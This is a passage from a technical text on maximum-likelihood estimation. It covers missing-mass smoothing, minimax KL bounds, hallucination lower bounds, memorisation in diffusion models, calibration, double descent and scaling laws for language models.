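The maximum-likelihood table omits this 4%, so it must overestimate the probability of some of the species it contains. Good's general formula gives all outcomes that occur k times a total probability of (k + 1)Nₖ₊₁/n, where Nₖ₊₁ is the number of outcomes that occur k + 1 times. Only one species has a count of two, so the four species with one bird share 2 × 1/100, or 0.005 each, which is half their observed frequency. The formula is unreliable for high counts. It gives the species with 40 birds zero probability because no species has 41, so people use it only for low counts or smooth the numbers Nₖ first.

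### Adding imaginary observations

An older repair is to add a fixed amount a to every count, so that an outcome with count Nᵢ gets the probability

$$\frac{N_i+a}{n+Ka}.$$

Adding 1 to each outcome's count before normalising gives the Laplace estimator, and adding ½ gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Each is the Bayesian posterior mean under a particular prior. Suppose there are two outcomes, the first has probability θ, and we consider every value of θ equally likely before seeing any data. After the first outcome occurs h times in n draws, the probability of each θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The mean of this distribution is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's formula. A prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which favours values near 0 and 1, gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Similar priors over the probabilities of K outcomes give the general formula.

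The table below applies the three methods to an event that did not occur in 100 draws.

| Method | Probability given to the event | KL divergence if its true probability is 0.01 | KL divergence if it is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Add ½ | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| Add 1 | 0.0098 | 0.000002 | 0.0093 |

Adding 1 does almost perfectly when the true probability happens to be 0.01 and worse than adding ½ when it is much smaller.

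With many outcomes, the imaginary observations can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose "Los" occurs 100 times in a corpus, always before "Angeles", and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Adding 1 to every count gives "Angeles" a probability after "Los" of 101/50,100, or about 0.002. If "Angeles" is the only word that can follow "Los", the KL divergence is 6.2 nats.

This was a practical problem for *n-gram models*, the leading language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the counts of what had followed the previous one or two words. A single unseen word triple gave a text zero probability. In 1987 Slava Katz used the Good–Turing estimate to decide how much probability to hold back for unseen continuations, and divided it among them using the counts for a shorter context. In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney improved the division by counting how many different words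 each word had followed. "Angeles" may be common, but it rarely follows any word except "Los", so their method gives it little probability after an unfamiliar word. Neural networks need no separate smoothing step, because the softmax never produces a zero and contexts share parameters.

### The best achievable error

Adding 1 guarantees a finite expected error for every true distribution, and the proof is short. The expected KL divergence of the Laplace estimator is

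$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\ln\frac{p_i\,(n+K)}{N_i+1}.$$

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/(Nᵢ + 1) is at most 1/((n + 1)pᵢ). Each expected logarithm is therefore at most ln((n + K)/(n + 1)), and so is their weighted average. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (Canonne, Sun and Suresh, 2023) quotes this bound, which is less than (K − 1)/n.

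A cleverer choice of added counts halves the error. Dietrich Braess and Thomas Sauer proved in 2004 that, for large n, the lowest expected error that any method can guarantee for every true distribution is about

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

Statisticians call such a guarantee *minimax*. It agrees with the d/(2n) law because K probabilities that sum to one have d = K − 1 free parameters.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 nats in the next-token distribution after one particular context takes 49,999/0.02 occurrences of that context, or about 2.5 million. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains the average two-token context only about 4,000 times, and there are more possible three-token contexts than tokens in the corpus. A table that keeps separate counts for each context therefore cannot reach this accuracy in most contexts.

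These figures cover the worst case, in which all 50,000 tokens are plausible. Most contexts allow far fewer continuations. Yoon and Chakraborty (2026), in *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions*, measure this with the *effective support size*

$$s=\sum_x \min\{n\,p(x),\,1\},$$

in which an outcome counts fully if its expected number of occurrences is at least one, and partly otherwise. If a method can assume a limit on s, the best guaranteed KL divergence is of order (s/n) ln(eK/s). With ten plausible tokens out of 50,000, this is about 95/n, so 0.01 nats takes around 9,500 occurrences, ignoring a constant factor.

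### Guarantees for a single sample

An expected error is an average over many possible samples, but a user has only one. With a large vocabulary, the error from one sample is usually close to that average. Canonne and colleagues found that, when all K outcomes are equally likely, the KL divergence of the Laplace estimator after n draws has a standard deviation of about √(K/2)/n. With 50,000 outcomes and 2.5 million draws, that is 0.00006 nats.

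Rare unlucky samples matter more when K is small. Suppose all n draws give the same outcome, A. Either A is certain, or some other outcome may have probability t = ln(1/δ)/n, which leaves a probability of about δ that it is missing from the sample. The sample does not show which of the other K − 1 outcomes this might be. If the estimator divides a total probability of t evenly among them, its divergence in the second case is t ln(K − 1). Setting aside more probability would reduce that divergence but increase the divergence if A is certain.

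This trade-off puts a term of order ln K × ln(1/δ)/n into the error that any method can guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Van der Hoeven and colleagues showed that the best guarantee lies between

$$\frac{K+\ln K\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{K\ln\ln K+\ln K\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

up to constant factors. In independent work, Jaouad Mourtada proved in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) that the lower figure is the right one. To reach it, the method adds either 1 or ln(1/δ)/K to each count, whichever is larger, so the added amount depends on the confidence required. Squared total variation and squared Hellinger distance have no factor of ln K in front of ln(1/δ). Ignoring constants, the extra term exceeds K only if δ is below about 0.013 for ten outcomes, and for 50,000 outcomes only if δ is smaller than any practical use would require.

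### Far more outcomes than observations

If n is much smaller than K, the best guaranteed KL divergence is of order ln(1 + K/n), and the best guaranteed total variation distance does not shrink. Yoon and Chakraborty give the example of texts of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ such texts. With a billion of them as training data, the bound on the Laplace estimator's expected error is about 11,064 nats per text. A model that gives every text the same probability, regardless of the data, has an error of at most 11,085 nats.

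Limiting the effective support size s would help, but less for KL divergence than for total variation. If s is 1% of the sample size n, the best guaranteed total variation distance is of order √(s/n), or 0.1. But the guaranteed KL divergence is of order 110 nats per text, because the method must spread some probability over 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible texts to avoid infinite loss.

Whole documents do not satisfy even this assumption. The effective support size is, up to a constant factor, the expected number of different outcomes in the sample, and in a deduplicated corpus every document is different. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is then 1, so practically every new document will be absent from the corpus. No method can learn the probabilities of documents from their counts alone, so a method can succeed only by making assumptions about how documents are related.

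The problem is milder for words. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni, in *Probability Estimation in the Rare-Events Regime*, study sources whose vocabulary grows in proportion to the sample size n, with every word's probability of order 1/n. In the simplest case, there are n equally likely words and n draws. About 37% of the words never appear, and the total variation distance between the empirical distribution and the truth stays near 0.37 however large n becomes. Maximum likelihood is consistent for discrete data when the true distribution is fixed and has finite entropy, but here the distribution changes with n. Wagner and colleagues prove that the Good–Turing estimate still converges to the total probability of the unseen words, although the sample does not determine the probability of any particular one.

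### Facts that occur once

Missing mass also limits how truthful a language model can be. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Their theorem concerns *arbitrary* facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the training documents are independent, contain no errors and each state at most one arbitrary fact.

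The argument also assumes that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. The model must be *calibrated* too, meaning that for any probability z, the statements it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. Under these conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which is the Good–Turing estimate.

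Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all the others. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, and let the *singleton rate* r be the number of prompts that receive an answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with probability at least 99%, any training method returns a model with

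$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; r-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\Delta .$$

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The last term, Δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to the set of responses whose probability under the model is above 1/m.

Suppose the prompts ask for people's birthdays, so m = 364, and r is 20%. The Good–Turing argument implies that about 20% of new documents will state a birthday that the training data lack. A calibrated model must state dates in such cases about as often as real documents do, but it can only guess them, so it is wrong 364 times in 365. If it always said "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, it would give that response too much probability, and Δ would be about 20%.

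The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 people's birthdays occur once and 80 people's occur ten times each, the rate is 20 out of 820 statements, or 2.4%. The bound also depends on sample size. With a singleton rate of 20% and a calibrated model, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above r, so the bound cannot be much improved.

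Real text in this setting contains no false statements, so a model with a 20% error rate has a total variation distance of at least 0.2 from the true distribution and a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats per response.

The theorem bears on maximum likelihood because log loss pushes models towards calibration. Let A be the set of high-probability responses. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for each response in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the expected loss with respect to s is q(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is Δ. If Δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so a model that can approximate this change is not yet at a minimum.

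*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the rate of false statements rose approximately in proportion to the share of facts that occurred once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate in some cases, but it also increased miscalibration and KL divergence.

### Objections to the lower bound

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had no training after pretraining. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but its log loss on ordinary text is very high. Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain only as often as abstentions appear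 in that text. Later training can teach a model to abstain more often, but it makes the model less calibrated.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of abstaining by asking each model 4,326 factual questions twice and counting inconsistent answers as abstentions. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the more cautious version lower, which the paper gives as one reason models continue to guess after pretraining.

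Retrieval is another way to avoid the theorem's limit, because a model that can search for an obituary has information beyond its N training examples. The theorem still applies to a birthday when the search finds nothing. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database even if it contains only facts from the training data, because some errors have a different cause. Book and article titles usually occur many times in a corpus, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

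Many facts follow a pattern. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls such facts *systematic*. The lower bound does not cover them because the pattern makes some unseen statements more likely to be true than others. In practice, the boundary between systematic and other facts is gradual. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a person whose next lunch is easy to predict because they eat the same lunch every day.

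Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration without abstaining does not help a model avoid false statements if it still produces statements that the training data lack. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true. Whatever probability the model gives to unseen statements, on average at most a thousandth of it falls on true ones. By Markov's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of it falls on false ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a different formal setting, which has no true probabilities, and constructs collections of languages for which no generator can get below a given error rate, however small a part of the language it covers.

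A model that only repeats true statements from its training data never makes an error, and it is consistent with all these theorems. Exact maximum likelihood produces such a model if the model class contains every distribution, because the result is the empirical distribution. This model's miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass, so the lower bound on its error rate is zero. The argument that log loss leads to calibration uses the expected loss on new text, whereas training minimises the loss on the sample. The lower bound is therefore informative only for models whose training loss is a good estimate of their loss on new text.

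## Models flexible enough to reproduce the training set

Maximum-likelihood training brings a model as close to the empirical distribution p̂ as the model class allows. When the class has no limits, the exact solution is therefore p̂ itself, as Wellner notes in *Maximum Likelihood in modern times* (2015). This model can only generate outcomes that appear in the training set, so its held-out loss is infinite if the held-out data contain any other outcome. With continuous data, the likelihood may have no maximum.

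### A likelihood without a maximum

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz gave the standard example of an unbounded likelihood in 1956. In the simple version in Minka's *Pathologies of Orthodox Statistics* (2001), each observation comes from a standard normal distribution with probability ½ and otherwise from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ equals the first observation and σ shrinks toward zero, the density at that observation is at least about 0.2/σ, which grows without limit. Every other observation keeps at least half of its standard normal density, so the likelihood of the whole sample also grows without limit.

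For 100 observations, giving half the weight to the narrow curve lowers the log-likelihood by at most 69 nats compared with a standard normal, and a width of 10⁻³¹ raises it by more than that. Le Cam gives the narrow curve a weight far too small for any experiment to detect, and the likelihood is still unbounded.

Minka points out that the likelihood also has well-behaved local maxima. A search from a reasonable guess often stops at one of them and returns a sensible fit, but that fit is not the maximum-likelihood estimate.

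The damage is greater when every training point has its own narrow curve. Suppose the true density is 1 between 0 and 1, so the true distribution has a loss of zero. Suppose also that the 100 training points are in the most favourable arrangement, evenly spaced 0.01 apart, and that the model is the average of 100 normal curves of width s, one centred on each point.

| Width s of each curve | Training loss, nats | Expected held-out loss, nats |
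|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.003 | −0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | −1.38 | 2.77 |
| 0.0001 | −3.69 | 413 |
| 0.00001 | −5.99 | 41,661 |

When the width s is small, each tenfold reduction in s lowers the training loss by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The same reduction multiplies the held-out loss by about 100, because that loss includes the squared distance to the nearest training point divided by 2s².

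### Limits on the model class

The simplest repair is a lower bound on the width. A fixed bound makes the likelihood finite, but it excludes the true distribution if the true width is smaller, and the true width is unknown. Tanaka and Takemura (2005), in *Strong Consistency of MLE for Finite Uniform Mixtures*, let the bound shrink as the sample size n grows. They proved that, for mixtures of a fixed number of uniform distributions, maximum likelihood is consistent if the bound is proportional to exp(−nᵈ) for some d between 0 and 1. Their proof assumes that the true distribution can't be written as a mixture with fewer components.

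Consistency fails if the lower bound on the spike's width shrinks faster than e⁻ⁿ. With a bound of exp(−nᵈ), the narrowest spike adds about nᵈ nats to the log-likelihood through one observation, while the poor fit to the others lowers it by an amount proportional to n. When d is below 1, the loss eventually exceeds the gain. In a simulation with d of about 0.93, the spike still had the higher log-likelihood at 500 observations, 67.1 against 56.5 for the true distribution. By 1,000 observations, the true distribution had the higher log-likelihood, 117.9 against 104.7.

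Subtracting a penalty of 1/σ² from the log-likelihood during training works in a similar way. Narrowing a curve around one observation adds only ln(1/σ) to the log-likelihood, while the penalty grows much faster. At σ = 0.01 the gain is about 4.6 nats and the penalty is 10,000. This is equivalent to maximum a posteriori estimation with a prior that makes tiny widths very improbable.

A third method is to use a class that grows slowly with the sample, called a *sieve*. For example, we can fit a histogram with k equal bins to data whose true density rises linearly from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1. Estimating the bin probabilities from n observations typically adds about (k − 1)/(2n) nats of error, and treating the density as flat within each bin adds about 0.046/k². With 1,000 observations, the best number of bins is 6 and the total error is about 0.004 nats. With a million, the best number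 is 57 and the error is about 0.00004 nats. The best k grows like the cube root of n, so the class can eventually approximate any smooth density but always has far fewer bins than observations.

Some very large classes need none of these repairs. One example, from Wellner, is all densities on the positive numbers that never increase. Such a density is at least as high everywhere between 0 and x as it is at x, and its total area is 1, so its height at x is at most 1/x. This rules out arbitrarily high spikes at the observations. Maximum likelihood over this class is consistent and has no settings to tune. If the density may instead rise to a peak at an unknown point and then fall, the peak can be placed at any observation and made arbitrarily high, so the likelihood has no maximum.

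### What a diffusion model would learn from an exact fit

*Diffusion models*, which generate most AI images, have the same problem in a less obvious form. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to recover the originals by minimising the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. The training objective is not the likelihood, but *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) links the two by proving that the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is at most a weighted total, over all noise levels, of how far the network's denoising error exceeds the lowest possible error.

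On a finite training set x₁, …, xₙ, the denoiser with the lowest training error has an explicit formula. Given a noisy image y with noise of standard deviation σ, it returns a weighted average of the training images:

$$D(y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_i e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}} .$$

Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with values 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.6. At σ = 1 the formula gives 0.525, a blend of the two. At σ = 0.1 it gives 0.99995, almost exactly the nearer one. As the noise level falls during generation, each sample therefore ends on a training image. At any noise level, this denoiser corresponds to a distribution with one normal curve of width σ around each training image, as in the table above.

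Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that a diffusion model at the exact optimum avoids copying its training images only if the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. No dataset is that large, so diffusion models' ability to produce new images depends on how far training falls short of the optimum.

### When trained networks start to copy

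Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs and gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either set. This is good evidence that the result no longer depended on the sample, but the networks could still share an error because they had the same architecture and training method.

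Bonnaire and colleagues tracked when copying began during training, using a network with 4 million parameters and training sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey face images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than about a third of its distance to the second nearest. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, so roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. With 32,768 images, the training and held-out losses were still close after 11 million steps.

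Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so that each image appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. The time at which copying began was still proportional to the number of images, so small sets do not lead to copying simply because the network sees each image more often. Bonnaire and colleagues explain the result by splitting the optimal denoiser into a smooth part, which is almost the same for any large sample, and a jagged part specific to the training images. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as the number of images grows.

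Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 colour images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set as held-out loss began to diverge from training loss, the model produced no copies and its images were close to the real ones in overall statistics. Onset was also proportional to sample size for a text model that fills in masked characters, trained on up to 262,144 characters.

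More recent experiments in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) and *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) confirm that larger networks need more training images before they stop copying and generate new ones. In the second paper, the share of new images rose from 34% with 512 training images to 100% with 1,024 for one network, and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. The paper warns that the number of training steps was fixed, so the networks saw each image more often in the smaller sets, which partly determines the training-set size at which copying stops.

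### Classifiers that fit every label

An exact fit does less harm in classifiers. The training set doesn't determine the correct label between the training inputs, so many different functions fit every label, and some of them predict well. For a diffusion model, a noisy image can fall anywhere, and the formula above determines the best output at every point, so only one function fits exactly. For this reason, Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that theories of harmless overfitting in classifiers do not carry over to diffusion models.

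When a linear classifier can separate the training labels perfectly, its training loss has no minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this case. After t steps, the weights are approximately

$$w(t) \approx \hat w \,\ln t,$$

where ŵ points in the *maximum-margin* direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The log-odds of the correct label for those examples are about ln t. Their probability is therefore about 0.999 after a thousand steps and 0.999999 after a million, and the training loss falls roughly like 1/t.

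A new example on the wrong side of the boundary, 0.3 times as far from it as the nearest training examples, has log-odds of about −0.3 ln t after t steps. Its loss therefore rises from about 2.2 nats after a thousand steps to 4.2 after a million, and keeps rising without limit. If the model has a nonzero probability of misclassifying a new example, its expected loss also grows without limit as its weights grow.

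The direction of the weights depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Suppose the only training example has the features (2, 1) and the label "yes". Gradient descent from zero produces weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, choosing the one that reduces the loss fastest, so it uses only the first feature. Both drive the training loss to zero. For a new example with the features (−1, 3), gradient descent predicts "yes" and coordinate descent predicts "no".

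This preference for particular solutions is called *implicit bias*. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how margin-based bounds can explain why models trained by gradient descent classify new examples well. *Position* (2026) describes later work that extended the maximum-margin result to a family of deep networks and found that margins kept growing after the networks had fitted every label. These results concern the predicted label and don't guarantee that the predicted probability, which approaches 0 or 1 in any case, is accurate.

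### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that an image classifier's labels can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. During part of a network's training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose.

A model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. In a simplified two-class example, suppose a model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 every time and is right 71% of the time. Later, it gives a probability of 0.99 every time and is right 73% of the time.

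| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 73% |
| Probability given to the chosen label | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Held-out log loss, nats | 0.743 | 1.251 |
| Loss if the probability matched the accuracy | 0.602 | 0.583 |
| Loss due to overconfidence | 0.140 | 0.668 |

The *refinement error* (fourth row) and the *calibration error* (fifth row) add up to the log loss. The model has become better at telling the classes apart, but its overconfidence has raised the log loss by more than this improvement lowered it.

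*Temperature scaling* removes most of this overconfidence. It divides the network's scores by a single number T before the softmax, and chooses T to minimise the loss on held-out data. In the example, T = 4.6 turns 0.99 into 0.73. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

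Modern networks are not always so overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, for some newer model families, calibration worsened only slowly when the test images differed from the training images. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work, which found that large models that see each training example once are often well calibrated, but that repeated passes over a dataset still produce overconfidence and fine-tuning can spoil the calibration of a pretrained model.

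Berta and colleagues also found that the refinement and calibration errors are lowest at different times in training. The usual rule, stopping when the total loss is lowest, is therefore a compromise. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then applying that scaling. This gave a lower test loss than the usual rule across several types of model and data.

### Double descent

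Adding parameters can also improve a model's predictions after it can already fit the training set exactly. As the number of parameters grows, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where an exact fit becomes possible, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern, called *double descent*, in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed it in deep networks soon afterwards.

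The prediction error can be calculated for a simple case of linear regression with 100 examples, p independent normal input variables with variance 1, and an outcome that is pure noise with variance 1. With more than 100 variables, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The fit adds the following error to predictions of new outcomes:

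| Number of variables p | Added expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

At around 100 variables there is almost only one way to fit the noise, and it usually needs huge weights. With 1,000 variables, gradient descent can spread the fit over many small weights. If the variables did affect the outcome, the small weights would also understate their effects, so test error does not always fall lower in the second descent than in the first.

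The second descent depends on holding the noise variance fixed. With 100 or more variables, the fit leaves no errors on the training data, so if training also estimates the variance, the estimate goes to zero and the likelihood to infinity, as with the narrow normal curve. The model would then predict the average outcome well but give a worthless distribution around it.

Calibration error can also peak near the point of exact fit. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found this peak in a model of classification, and temperature scaling removed it.

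### Why training stops short of the maximum

The consistency argument assumes that training finds the maximiser (premise 7), but the models in this section usually succeed only when it doesn't. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves this for logistic regression with normally distributed variables and at least as many parameters as examples, when the true distribution belongs to the model class. With a well-chosen stopping time, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows, but if gradient descent runs forever, the expected log loss is infinite. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a similar consistency result for early-stopped networks with one hidden layer, without assuming that the true distribution has any particular form.

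Stopping training early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues compared the weights along the gradient descent path with the weights that minimise the loss plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. At matching points, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

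Researchers disagree about what does the most to stop diffusion models from copying their training data. Marion and Wu group the explanations by whether they concern network capacity, optimisation or architecture.

According to the capacity explanation, a network with too few parameters for its dataset cannot store the images. Bigger networks need larger training sets to avoid copying, which supports this explanation. But Favero and colleagues' networks had tens of thousands of parameters per image and still produced new images before they began to copy. Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters and found that the larger ones started copying sooner but produced better images beforehand. The ratio of parameters to images cannot explain both effects.

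Of the optimisation explanations, training time has the most direct evidence. In three independent sets of experiments, the training time before copying began was proportional to the number of images, and for large datasets it is longer than any realistic training run. Another proposal is that large learning rates prevent copying, because large steps cannot settle into a very sharp minimum and the minimum that reproduces the data is usually sharp. Marion and Wu found that larger learning rates gave better images, but the benefit appeared during training, whereas under this theory it should appear at the end.

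The architecture explanation is that networks built for images favour functions that suit photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks denoised images using smooth waves that follow the contours of objects, which is close to optimal for images made of smooth regions. On artificial images for which other patterns were better, the networks still partly used the waves and denoised less well, which shows that the bias exists and can cause errors as well as prevent them.

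These explanations are compatible, since the architecture determines which functions are easy to learn and the training time limits how far learning goes. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why large diffusion models do not copy, and ask what they learn instead. By contrast, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. Much of the disagreement is over what "generalise" means. The experiments show that models can produce images that are not copies, but not that they produce them with the right probabilities. Standard image-quality scores help little, because in Marion and Wu's runs they were nearly the same whether computed against training images or held-out ones, even when the model had begun to copy. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions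 in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), earlier theory did not predict when models would change from copying to producing new images on complex datasets.

Wald's proof covers any fit whose likelihood on the sample is at least that of the true distribution, not only the maximiser. One of Wu and colleagues' stopping rules halts gradient descent at the first step that meets this condition. In a small class, every fit that meets it is close to the truth once the sample is large. A class that can reproduce the sample also contains many qualifying fits that are far from the truth, so the result depends on which qualifying fit the optimiser reaches first. Nobody can apply the rule in practice, because it requires the training loss of the unknown true distribution. Engineers instead stop when the held-out loss starts to rise.

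## How far the guarantee holds for pretrained language models

Image generators and classifiers can often copy their training sets, but developers usually train large language models on many more tokens than the models have parameters. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 or GPT-5, but Hewitt and Deas list several sizes that other developers have disclosed. The last column below applies the d/(2n) law, with each token counted as an example.

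| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | d/(2n), nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, largest version | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 385 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 0.023 |

If the law held, Pinsker's inequality would typically put DeepSeek-V3's probability for any set of possible next tokens within about 0.11 of the true one. But the law assumes that training reaches the exact maximum, and one pass through the corpus stops well short of it. The law also assumes that every parameter affects the distribution, whereas many changes to a network's parameters barely alter it, and DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token.

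Neighbouring tokens are dependent, but the derivation can still treat each token as an example if the model class contains the true distribution. In that case, the slope of the loss on each token at the true parameters averages zero given the text before it, so the slopes on different tokens are uncorrelated. If the class doesn't contain the true distribution, the slopes within a document can be positively correlated, and the effective sample size then falls towards the number of documents.

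Experiments with small models show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to held-out loss. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained networks of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, repeated many times. The law gives an error of 0.75 nats for 1.5 billion parameters and 0.08 for 153 million, yet the larger network had the lower held-out loss, 2.98 against 3.33.

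### Splitting the loss into three parts

Developers predict losses with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one splits the held-out loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens into

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

E is the loss that remains however far the model and its training text are scaled up. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula in 2022, in work named after their model Chinchilla, and obtained E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The computation required for training is proportional to N × D, and the loss for a given computing budget is lowest when N grows as the 0.45th power of the budget and D as the 0.55th. Hewitt and Deas give both α and β as roughly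 0.5, which is closer to these powers than to the fitted exponents.

| Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 685 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1.69 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.81 |

The last row, which has the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, lies far outside the range of the fitted runs and is only an illustration. Its data term is nearly four times the 0.023 nats from the d/(2n) law. Halving the data term in the scaling law takes about 12 times as much text, while halving d/(2n) takes twice as much.

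We would expect loss to fall this slowly if much of it came from rare facts and patterns. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, each once it has occurred often enough, and that their frequencies follow a power law. The total frequency of the pieces still too rare to learn is a missing mass, counted over facts and patterns instead of whole documents. If the k-th most common piece has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.39), this total falls like D^(−0.28), which matches the fitted exponent.

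The split resembles the one for a histogram, where narrower bins reduce one error but increase the estimation error. Here, however, the data term does not depend on N, so according to the formula, adding parameters never increases the error. This describes ordinary pretraining fairly well, but not training on scarce text.

### One pass over fresh text

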